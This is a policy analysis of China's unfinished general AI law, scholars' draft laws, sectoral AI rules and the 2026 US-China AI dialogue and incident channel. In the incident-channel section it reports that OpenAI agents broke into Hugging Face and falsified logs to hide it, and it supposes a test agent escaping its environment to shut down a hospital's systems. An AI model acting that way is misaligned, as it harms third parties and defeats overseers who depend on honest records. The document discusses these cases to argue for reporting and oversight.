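A general AI law could limit the capabilities of dangerous models, require laboratories to test them, and give officials the power to refuse their release. The Chinese government announced plans for an AI law in 2023. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a draft or a timetable.

### How the law lost its name

A few months after ChatGPT became famous, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina put it in August 2023. It listed the law among the bills it was preparing for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws between the legislature's yearly sessions. The State Council listed the bill again in its 2024 plan. It left the bill out of its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development"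 of AI.

Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, denied that the effort had stalled. According to AI Safety in China, she argued that yearly plans are not rigid and that the new wording pointed to changes across the legal system, for example in the Road Traffic Safety Law. The plans for 2026 partly support her, since a revision of that law is in both the State Council's plan and the legislature's, as a bill due for review.

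In the preface to its May 2026 legislative plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But none of the 14 draft laws at the head of its list is about AI. The NPC Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) planned to continue work on 15 bills and take up 19 new ones, and none of the 34 is about AI. The committee put AI legislation in a third group, of projects that others should research and draft and that it may review if circumstances allow. The same group includes laws on pharmacists, blood donation and rewards for people who bravely help others.

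At a meeting on 16 October, Premier Li Qiang's cabinet approved two bills from the higher groups, on teachers and on pricing, and sent them to the legislature. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the same meeting discussed progress on "AI+" and called for stronger risk assessment, but it lists no AI bill. The Standing Committee usually reads a bill three times, so even a draft submitted in early 2027 would be unlikely to become law before mid-year.

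### Promises to speed up

Officials nevertheless talked about AI legislation throughout 2026. In March the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030 and guides budgets and regulators' agendas. The plan mentions AI 30 times, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). It calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws, and risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only risks it gives as examples are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

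The NDRC was slightly more specific in its report to the same session. It wanted to advance AI legislation and speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's Standing Committee was more reserved. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that the committee planned "further research" on AI legislation but intended to enact or revise laws on several other subjects.

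After that, the promises became repetitive:

- In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
- In May, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation.
- In August, the diplomat Sun Xiaobo said that work on broader legislation was being sped up.
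- In November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the same.

Part of the apparent momentum toward a national AI law comes from translation. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that Wu promised to "accelerate legislation". According to the Chinese report on the news site Huanqiu, the government will speed up work to "study and advance" (研究推进) such legislation, which is a weaker commitment.

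Wang's remarks on 3 November give the most detail on what the rules might contain. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Wang promised safety standards for AI's whole life cycle and regular reviews to update outdated clauses. Developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities without being asked. A legal duty to disclose would be a real change from relying on what companies choose to announce. Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to lighten the burden on companies, and sandboxes for each industry. The article does not mention any power to halt a dangerous model.

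Three days later the Standing Committee ratified the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Chinese legislators have therefore approved an international AI governance body before receiving a general domestic AI bill. Meanwhile, local legislatures are experimenting with AI laws, which the state magazine Liaowang describes in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety regulation.

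### The scholars' drafts

Scholars have written what the government has not. Four groups of drafters have published proposals:

| Draft | Who wrote it | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Model law, first version August 2023, later revised up to version 3.0 | A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by Zhou Hui | A dedicated AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities, extra duties for foundation models |
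| Scholars' draft, 2024 | A team led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law | Duties according to risk, closer governance of advanced AI, a fuller system of liability |
| AI Basic Law 1.0, April 2026 | A team at Nanjing University led by Chen Kun | 13 pages of principles, with details left to later rules |
| Expert draft 1.0, October 2026 | Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes | Protection of users' rights, fewer overlapping duties for companies |

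The CASS model law was the first to single out the most capable models. In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2023), Articles 25 and 50 require human control through oversight and technical means, even when AI works autonomously. Article 43 covers foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications. According to DigiChina's forum on the draft, an independent body made up mainly of outsiders would have to report on them every year. That would make companies more open, but a yearly report could easily come too late, since Z.ai more than doubled its model's scores at writing attacks in about two months.

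The Nanjing draft defines high-risk AI partly by its use in fields such as critical infrastructure, finance and healthcare. It also includes systems that could cause systemic risk through abilities such as automated decision-making, "social mobilization" and large-scale content distribution. This second criterion resembles the test in the 2023 measures on generative AI, which focuses on public opinion. A regulator could probably apply the draft's broad wording to a coding model that writes cyberattacks, though not easily.

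*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the CASS team's draft, goes furthest on checks before release. It proposes a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a licence, combined with a registry. The list's effect would depend on who writes it and whether it includes dangerous capabilities. The draft from Zhang's team takes a lighter approach. Article 9, in CSET's translation, would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audits, but it sets no result that would block a release.

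The Zhejiang drafters seem to want fewer checks before release. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many advance procedures, and heavy burdens on small firms. Those complaints are reasonable, given how much of the current testing concerns political content, but a law that only removed procedures would leave officials knowing less about the models.

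The drafters have been hesitant about open-weight models. The CASS team added open-source governance to version 3.0 of its model law. In 2025 Zhou and Zhang published an article in the journal *Science* with other specialists, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, they presented the exemption of research and open-source releases as a strength of Chinese regulation, but acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Fu and Wu's involvement is notable because their companies publish model weights, though a more cautious approach could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

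On liability, Zhang's team would hold developers, providers and users responsible for their own activities under Article 7 in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. The CASS team adds a "safe harbor" that limits generative AI providers' liability under certain conditions. The Nanjing draft divides duties among developers, providers, deployers and users.

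On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for AI disputes. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) says the court did so "on the express premise" that China has no dedicated AI law. In general, a company is liable only if it was at fault. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* (2026) explains that existing laws make exceptions, such as product liability for a robot or a car.

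Suppose a criminal downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a hospital. Under the Chinese text, which Mondaq also prints, the exception for products covers AI in physical form, so the hospital would probably have to prove that the developer was at fault. The judge would consider the developer's precautions, what was technically possible, and the different degrees of control that developers of open and closed models have. People who give away code modules and explain their functions and risks may escape liability, but the court does not settle whether a whole model's weights count as a code module.

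### Do the drafts carry any weight?

None of the drafts has legal force, and the government has not adopted any of them as its own bill. They have influenced debate more than legislation. Introducing *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium with Zhou, Zhang and six other scholars, the editors of a Chinese university journal wrote that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the aims, structure and rules of such a law were still in dispute.

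That agreement has since weakened. Zhou himself conceded in late 2025 that Chinese jurists disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive law, AI Safety in China reports. In April 2026 two articles in state media called conditions "not ripe" for a unified law and a systematic one "not advisable", according to a later issue of the newsletter. By then Zhang, who led one of the drafts, was praising China for relying on targeted responses instead of "a single overarching law".

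The drafts are therefore poor predictions of what the government will enact, and are more useful as a source of clauses that ministries can borrow one at a time. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law scholar at CASS, told Legal Daily in July that he would take a similar approach. For the next three to five years, he would focus on data, liability and international governance, and give algorithm filing and safety assessments a stronger legal basis.

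That last suggestion matters because, under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through its own rules; that requires a law or an act of the State Council. The CAC can make companies file and test, but it could not on its own create a formal licence for releasing frontier models.

### What the state does instead

The government has added an article on AI, Article 20, to the existing Cybersecurity Law, in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, the state supports AI research, data and computing power, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion and, as AI Safety in China points out, gives developers no new duties.

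Narrow rules can be much stricter, as the one on AI companions shows. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, and the final rule took effect in July. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and makes providers offer modes for different age groups. Regulators also made concessions to industry, such as limiting the rule to services with continuous emotional interaction. The draft required a person to take over when a user was suicidal, but the final rule instead requires providers to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

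The process took under eight months. Regulators could act quickly because they had a specific product, an obvious group of victims and a harm that parents understand. Other agencies have issued measures for their own fields. Jincheng Tongda's summer digest describes guidance from the financial regulator that requires insurers to get a risk committee's approval before using AI to decide claims. etnet reports that in November the National Data Administration proposed allowing reduced liability for AI companies that take reasonable precautions against illegal output.

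In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued a less noticed set of measures on AI ethics review. Unlike the chatbot rules, these can apply to a model that nobody has released. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. But a company appoints its own committee or pays an outside centre to do the review. The measures forbid the same centre from doing both reviews of a project. This removes one conflict of interest, but a committee still depends on the company that appoints it.

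### Preparing for an emergency

The authorities also prepare for AI accidents. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks that officials should watch. In September of that year TC260 published a guideline for companies that provide AI services. It covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades incidents by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society:

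| Grade | Severity | TC260's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

Companies should have a response team, run drills, monitor their models and use automatic alarms. After an incident, they should classify it, contain it, report significant cases to regulators and review what went wrong. Containment can mean suspending a service or retraining a model.

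The guideline would work reasonably well if a chatbot started giving out hacking techniques, which TC260 treats as a content incident. The provider could take the chatbot offline within minutes, but it could not shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people were running. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guideline and none to loss of control. Even so, companies that practise responding to leaks and misinformation will have people and reporting lines ready for more serious incidents.

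The government's own preparations may be less advanced. At the March session, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for an emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills. His request suggests that no such mechanism was working well.

### Commitments that companies make themselves

The state still leaves much to the companies that develop the most advanced models. AI Safety in China reports that 13 companies signed commitments on agents under the AI Industry Alliance after the December 2024 pledge on safety testing. A company that breaks its commitments can damage its reputation and perhaps lose goodwill with officials, but the pledges carry no legal penalty.

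Some developers outside China have adopted frontier safety policies, in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework of this kind in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a developer should not cross. The framework comes closer to a rule for when to stop than any current Chinese regulation does. But it is voluntary, and a developer under pressure from competitors can move its lines, as Moonshot can already do under its promise on cyber capability.

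### Who would have to stop?

Consider a developer whose model, still in training, has begun to give useful help with a biological weapon. The current measures would affect the developer as follows:

| Measure | Legal force | Would it oblige the developer to stop or withhold the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Law | No. It tells the state what to support and supervise |
| Rule on AI companions | Binding | No. It covers emotional services |
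| Ethics review | Binding | Possibly, if the company's committee or the expert reviewers refused the project |
| TC260's incident guideline | Guidance | No. It deals with incidents in AI services, mostly after they begin |
| Supreme People's Court guidance | Guides the courts | No. The developer may owe damages if someone is harmed |
| Company pledges and safety policies | Voluntary | Only if the company keeps its own promise |

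Neither the draft export controls nor the planned standard on agents would clearly stop the developer from finishing the model and using it in China.

Even though there is no explicit duty, Chinese officials can summon a company's managers, hold up its filings or tell it to wait, and few companies would refuse. The CAC has run a campaign under which models that have not filed face removal, according to Jincheng Tongda's digest. These powers are probably enough to stop a developer once senior officials know about a danger and agree that it is serious. But nothing in the table requires the developer to tell them in time, and officials have no published threshold for acting.

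Zhou proposed the most direct remedy in his 2025 essay. He argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. He calls this power a "safety valve" and wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. He would add it after a comprehensive law, so it might be years away. It would also need a duty to report test results, because the State Council cannot suspend a project it does not know about.

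### Small steps or a safety valve

The case for flexible rules is strongest where the technology changes quickly and mistakes are reversible. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) argues that China keeps up with AI by intervening when an application causes "tangible social concerns". Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", because the effects of a new technology can take about ten years to appear. In People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), Beijing Internet Court judge Yan Jun says that perfect rules at an early stage are unrealistic and may stifle innovation.

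A law written in 2023 might well have focused on chatbots and barely covered agents that break out of test environments. Regulators would then have had to work around it. Zhi would hold off on a unified law until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

Some critics of early legislation also distrust the motives behind it. The essay *中国人工智能立法* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that "risk anxiety" leads people to treat discrimination, job losses and loss of control as one problem that requires strict rules for all AI. This is a fair criticism of a law built around a long list of risks, but a weaker objection to a narrow duty for the few companies that train frontier models.

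Zhou answers that the present system is fragmented, weakly enforced and unclear about who has authority. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks are systemic. His argument is most convincing for harms that regulators cannot correct afterwards. Officials could revise the rule on AI companions if it proved too lax, but they could not recall published model weights, and a better rule would not stop a pathogen that was already spreading. Regulators who wait for "tangible" concerns would learn about such a danger at best from a foreign laboratory, and otherwise from the first disaster.

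Yet a general law would not necessarily close the gap. Officials describe the planned legislation in terms of "healthy development", and the Zhejiang drafters are trying to reduce the procedures that companies face. A comprehensive law along those lines could pass without requiring any tests for dangerous capabilities. The CAC and other ministries could, without waiting for the law, issue an ordinary department rule requiring frontier developers to run such tests and report the results, as they already do for political content. If they worked as fast as they did on AI companions, the rule could be in force within eight months. A formal power to license frontier models would take longer.

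## The talks with the United States on AI risk and military use

China is negotiating with the United States over AI risk before it has settled what its own frontier developers must do. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026. Their leaders have also reached understandings at summits, which each side then described separately. Both governments have announced a commitment on nuclear weapons and a plan to alert each other to AI incidents, but only American officials have described a wider commitment on military AI.

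### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks probably did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Six months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. The White House also said both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

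*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. If those talks did not cover nuclear decisions, other diplomacy probably deserves more of the credit. The United States had been pressing China for months to drop its long resistance to nuclear arms talks.

The nuclear statement probably required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. It also covers only the final decision. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a leader ordered a strike in response, the decision would still be under human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on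 red lines inside those systems and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

### A dialogue announced in Beijing

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos gave both sides a new reason to talk. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The ministry gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

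Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. This would be difficult for China because Beijing would have to restrict the open-weight releases that benefit Chinese companies and the state.

In an article published during the visit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. She supported cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, but only if it was reciprocal. In her view, China would not accept a place in a risk-assessment system that the United States had designed alone.

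Xiao Qian, also of CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed starting with technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance. That view is in tension with Cai's demand that AI governance include developing countries and not become a club of a few powers.

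None of these people was speaking for the government. The closest to an official position came from Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, who called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

### The September agreement

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Officials held them alongside trade negotiations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

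At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese continued to write "AI". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording.

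The main announcements compare as follows:

| Meeting | Whose account | Name of the dialogue | Risks named | What was agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | American | None | Military AI, in general terms | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent development of military AI |
| | Chinese | None | None reported | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
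| Beijing, May 2026 | American (Bessent) | Talks on "AI protocols" | Powerful models reaching non-state actors | To begin talks |
| | Chinese | Intergovernmental AI dialogue | None | To establish the dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | American | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | None in the announcement | A dialogue, with its next session by November; a channel for incidents; use of the term "SI" |
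| | Chinese | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | None in the announcement | A dialogue, with its next session in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | American (Bessent and Trump) | The SI dialogue | AI acting alone in major military operations | Human involvement in military decisions; agreement that minimum guardrails are a good thing |
| | Chinese | None reported | "Security risks associated with AI" | Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control |

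Bessent named almost all of the specific risks. Chinese officials agreed to discuss risks in general, leaving themselves free to decide later which ones they meant.

After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people involved on the Chinese side had described a plan to move on to concrete problems in November. It set out three possible directions. The first was to agree on how to grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The second was to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail. The third was to give China a full part in discussions of AI governance and include more countries.

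The second proposal goes further than either government's announcement. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the arrangement could not remain an oral promise and should include constraints on a side that failed to report. If Chinese negotiators proposed this in the talks, they were asking for a real obligation. However, a media account can suggest an idea without committing anyone to it.

### What Bessent and Xinhua reported from Shenzhen

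Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI. He said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had used much the same wording at the World AI Conference in July, where he was not speaking about weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems either, as the Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's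 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's international broadcaster, adds that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

Xi may have accepted the limit orally but preferred not to bind his army in public. Or he may have made his usual remark about human control, and Bessent applied it to warfare. The public record does not show which happened, but Beijing published a narrower promise on nuclear weapons in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason to be cautious about Bessent's account.

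Bessent's wording is also inconsistent. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An air defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, an officer could approve an offensive and then let software choose the targets.

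Trump's remarks left similar gaps. According to the Czech newspaper site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails. When reporters asked what minimal guardrails would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. But VOA reports that during the same trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

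Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and the three leaders issued a joint statement that dealt partly with reducing nuclear risks. The statement could have extended the nuclear promise of 2024 to Russia, as Sun had suggested in May. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not include AI in its list of the statement's subjects.

### Did the November session take place?

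The dialogue session that the leaders had promised for November was a meeting of officials, separate from the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the session for the 27th. It said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had chaired the September session and that officials were preparing the next one through the trade negotiations.

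There is no public confirmation that the session took place. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin three days before the reported date, still described the session as due in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a result, a list of participants or a new date. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the session until the next summit.

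That summit was days away. Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two militaries have met more often. In September the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials held two days of talks on this in Washington in early November, and a working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times reports that the militaries are also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that differing views within the American administration have slowed this. Its account of these meetings does not mention AI. The meetings could still help with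 AI incidents, because an officer who needs to explain that a drone malfunctioned will want a working phone line to someone they know.

### What the incident channel still needs

The September announcements did not define "incident" or name the agencies that would run the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

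American specialists disagree about when a government should use the AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China technology specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but would require the governments to share sensitive information more often. Waiting for serious harm would avoid most of that sharing, but some warnings would arrive after the damage.

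Suppose an agent that a Chinese company is testing breaks out of its test environment and shuts down the computers of an American hospital. For the channel to work, several things would have to happen:

1. The company would have to notice and inform the Chinese government. Triolo says both countries first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. China has promised such a duty but has not yet created one that clearly covers a model in testing.
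2. Technical staff in Beijing would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to pass on.
3. An official with the authority to speak for the government would have to contact the right American counterpart.
4. The Americans would have to believe that it was an accident.

The last step, assuring the other government that no deliberate attack is under way, may be the hardest. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that it is unclear how either government could do this. Sharing the agent's records might help, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a government could unknowingly pass on misleading evidence.

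The hospital case also involves a conflict of interest, because an honest report would embarrass a Chinese company and could give Washington a reason for new restrictions. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a period of tension depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A promise not to use reports as grounds for sanctions would make honest reporting easier, but neither government has announced one.

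### China's stated worries about military AI

China set out its position on military AI before the 2026 talks. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government called for people to keep control of weapons. The paper also addresses proliferation and dual-use chemicals. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and an arms race.

If one army uses AI to find targets and plan attacks within seconds, its opponent has less time to check whether a warning is real. The opponent can respond by automating more of its own decisions, which leaves both sides less time to correct a mistake. China's concern about proliferation is closer to what Bessent said in May about non-state actors, and AI that helps people produce dangerous chemicals would threaten both countries. Misuse by non-state actors is therefore a more natural subject for negotiation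 than the balance of military power, although open-weight models would remain a difficult part of those negotiations.

A state that trails its rival in military technology also has strategic reasons to warn about an arms race. American officials believe China trails in advanced chips, so the United States could give up more under a general limit on military AI. The Chinese warnings may still be sincere, since the weaker side has the most to fear from a faster opponent, but they are poor evidence of what China would accept if it were ahead.

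Public statements reveal even less about the Chinese army's practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and act faster than its adversaries. If he is right, the army is adding to the time pressure that Chinese diplomats warn about. The American military has similar incentives. Liao thinks that without clear limits, wartime commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations even when they formally make the decisions.

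He is one outside expert, and his remark describes an aim rather than a weapon in use. There is no public account of which decisions Chinese commanders have already delegated to software, or of how long an officer has to reject a recommended target. It is also unknown whether the army tests its systems for the failures that TC260 lists in civilian models, or what role, if any, AI has in China's nuclear warning systems. The army may have strict rules on all of this, but none appear in the civilian frameworks and standards or in the state security minister's September article.

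### Is Beijing negotiating in good faith?

Analysts disagree about what stands in the way of an agreement. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless pressured. A report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, finds promising signals in Chinese statements. Brookings has proposed a modest technical exchange. Asia Society's briefing on the talks identifies the two countries' bureaucracies as the main obstacle.

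The order of events partly supports the argument about pressure. Chinese officials agreed to a dialogue only after Anthropic had announced Mythos, and Matt Sheehan thought the Americans had pushed to put AI on the agenda in May. But prominent Chinese figures had asked for cooperation before the announcement. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. They do not set policy, but their appeals make it harder to attribute China's interest to pressure alone.

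The Shenzhen meeting in November is a poor test of the same argument. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump and spoke about keeping AI under human control. This could mean that pressure works, or that Beijing wanted stable relations for other reasons and treated AI as a minor part of them. The lack of binding terms is not evidence of Chinese bad faith either, because Trump opposes international rules on AI and said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

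What Chinese officials and state media have written supports MIRI's optimism better than what the government has agreed to. The dialogue and the incident channel appear in official Chinese texts, and Yuyuan Tantian treated models that escape human control as a subject for negotiation. These are real changes from 2024, when the two leaders dealt with AI mainly as a military technology. But MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building certain systems, and neither government has publicly discussed including this in the dialogue. MIRI also has reason to look for encouraging signs, since its plan cannot work without China.

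Brookings' proposal comes closest to what officials have said they would do. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Xiao had asked for something similar in May. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed that testing methods are on the agenda. But an exchange would suit the institutes that already test models in both countries, and neither side would have to hand over a model. Cai's condition would still apply, so American testers would have to learn from Chinese methods as well as explain their own.

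Abiri suggests in Caixin that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more useful than only exchanging testing methods, because a good test does little good if companies can skip it. It would also be more awkward for both governments, because Beijing does not publicly require tests for dangerous capabilities and Trump dislikes new rules.

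Asia Society's explanation fits how both governments have organised the talks. He Lifeng has enough rank to negotiate, but he would need agencies under other senior leaders to carry out a promise about testing or incident reports. The Treasury leads the talks on the American side but does not test AI. Bessent has also disagreed publicly over chip restrictions with the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

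Bureaucracy explains the slow start and the missing details better than it explains the missing text on military use. Xi commands the armed forces as well as the party, and his government published its nuclear promise in 2024. If he wanted to publish a similar promise on other weapons, no ministry could easily stop him. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, blames the rivalry between the two countries. He thinks China is close enough to catching up that it will not accept limits that might preserve the American lead, and that the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Chan of Brookings also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

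### What each side could verify

Good faith would matter less if each government could check what the other was doing. For most of the commitments so far, it cannot:

| Commitment | Who has reported it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | Almost nothing without access to secret command systems |
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both | Whether officials attend and what they share |
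| A channel for AI incidents | Both | Whether someone answers; unreported incidents only if they leave traces abroad |
| An exchange on testing before release | The United States, as an expectation | Whether the methods work, by repeating the tests |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | The United States | Almost nothing, since the terms have no agreed definition |
| Minimum guardrails | The United States | Nothing, since nobody has said what they are |

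TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Monitoring will remain difficult even if they define the understanding. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may be a few lines of code, which the owner can change after the inspection.

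Civilian models are easier to examine, though less so for Chinese testers. American and British testers assessed Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's permission, but the developers of the leading American models can refuse Chinese testers access. An agreement that let each side examine the other's models would therefore require more of American companies.

Over time, the incident channel could build a record of how honestly each government reports accidents. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, the Americans might find the evidence themselves and could then check whether Beijing had warned them promptly and truthfully. China could check American reports in the same way. A few honest reports of embarrassing accidents would be better evidence of good faith than another joint statement. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel yet.
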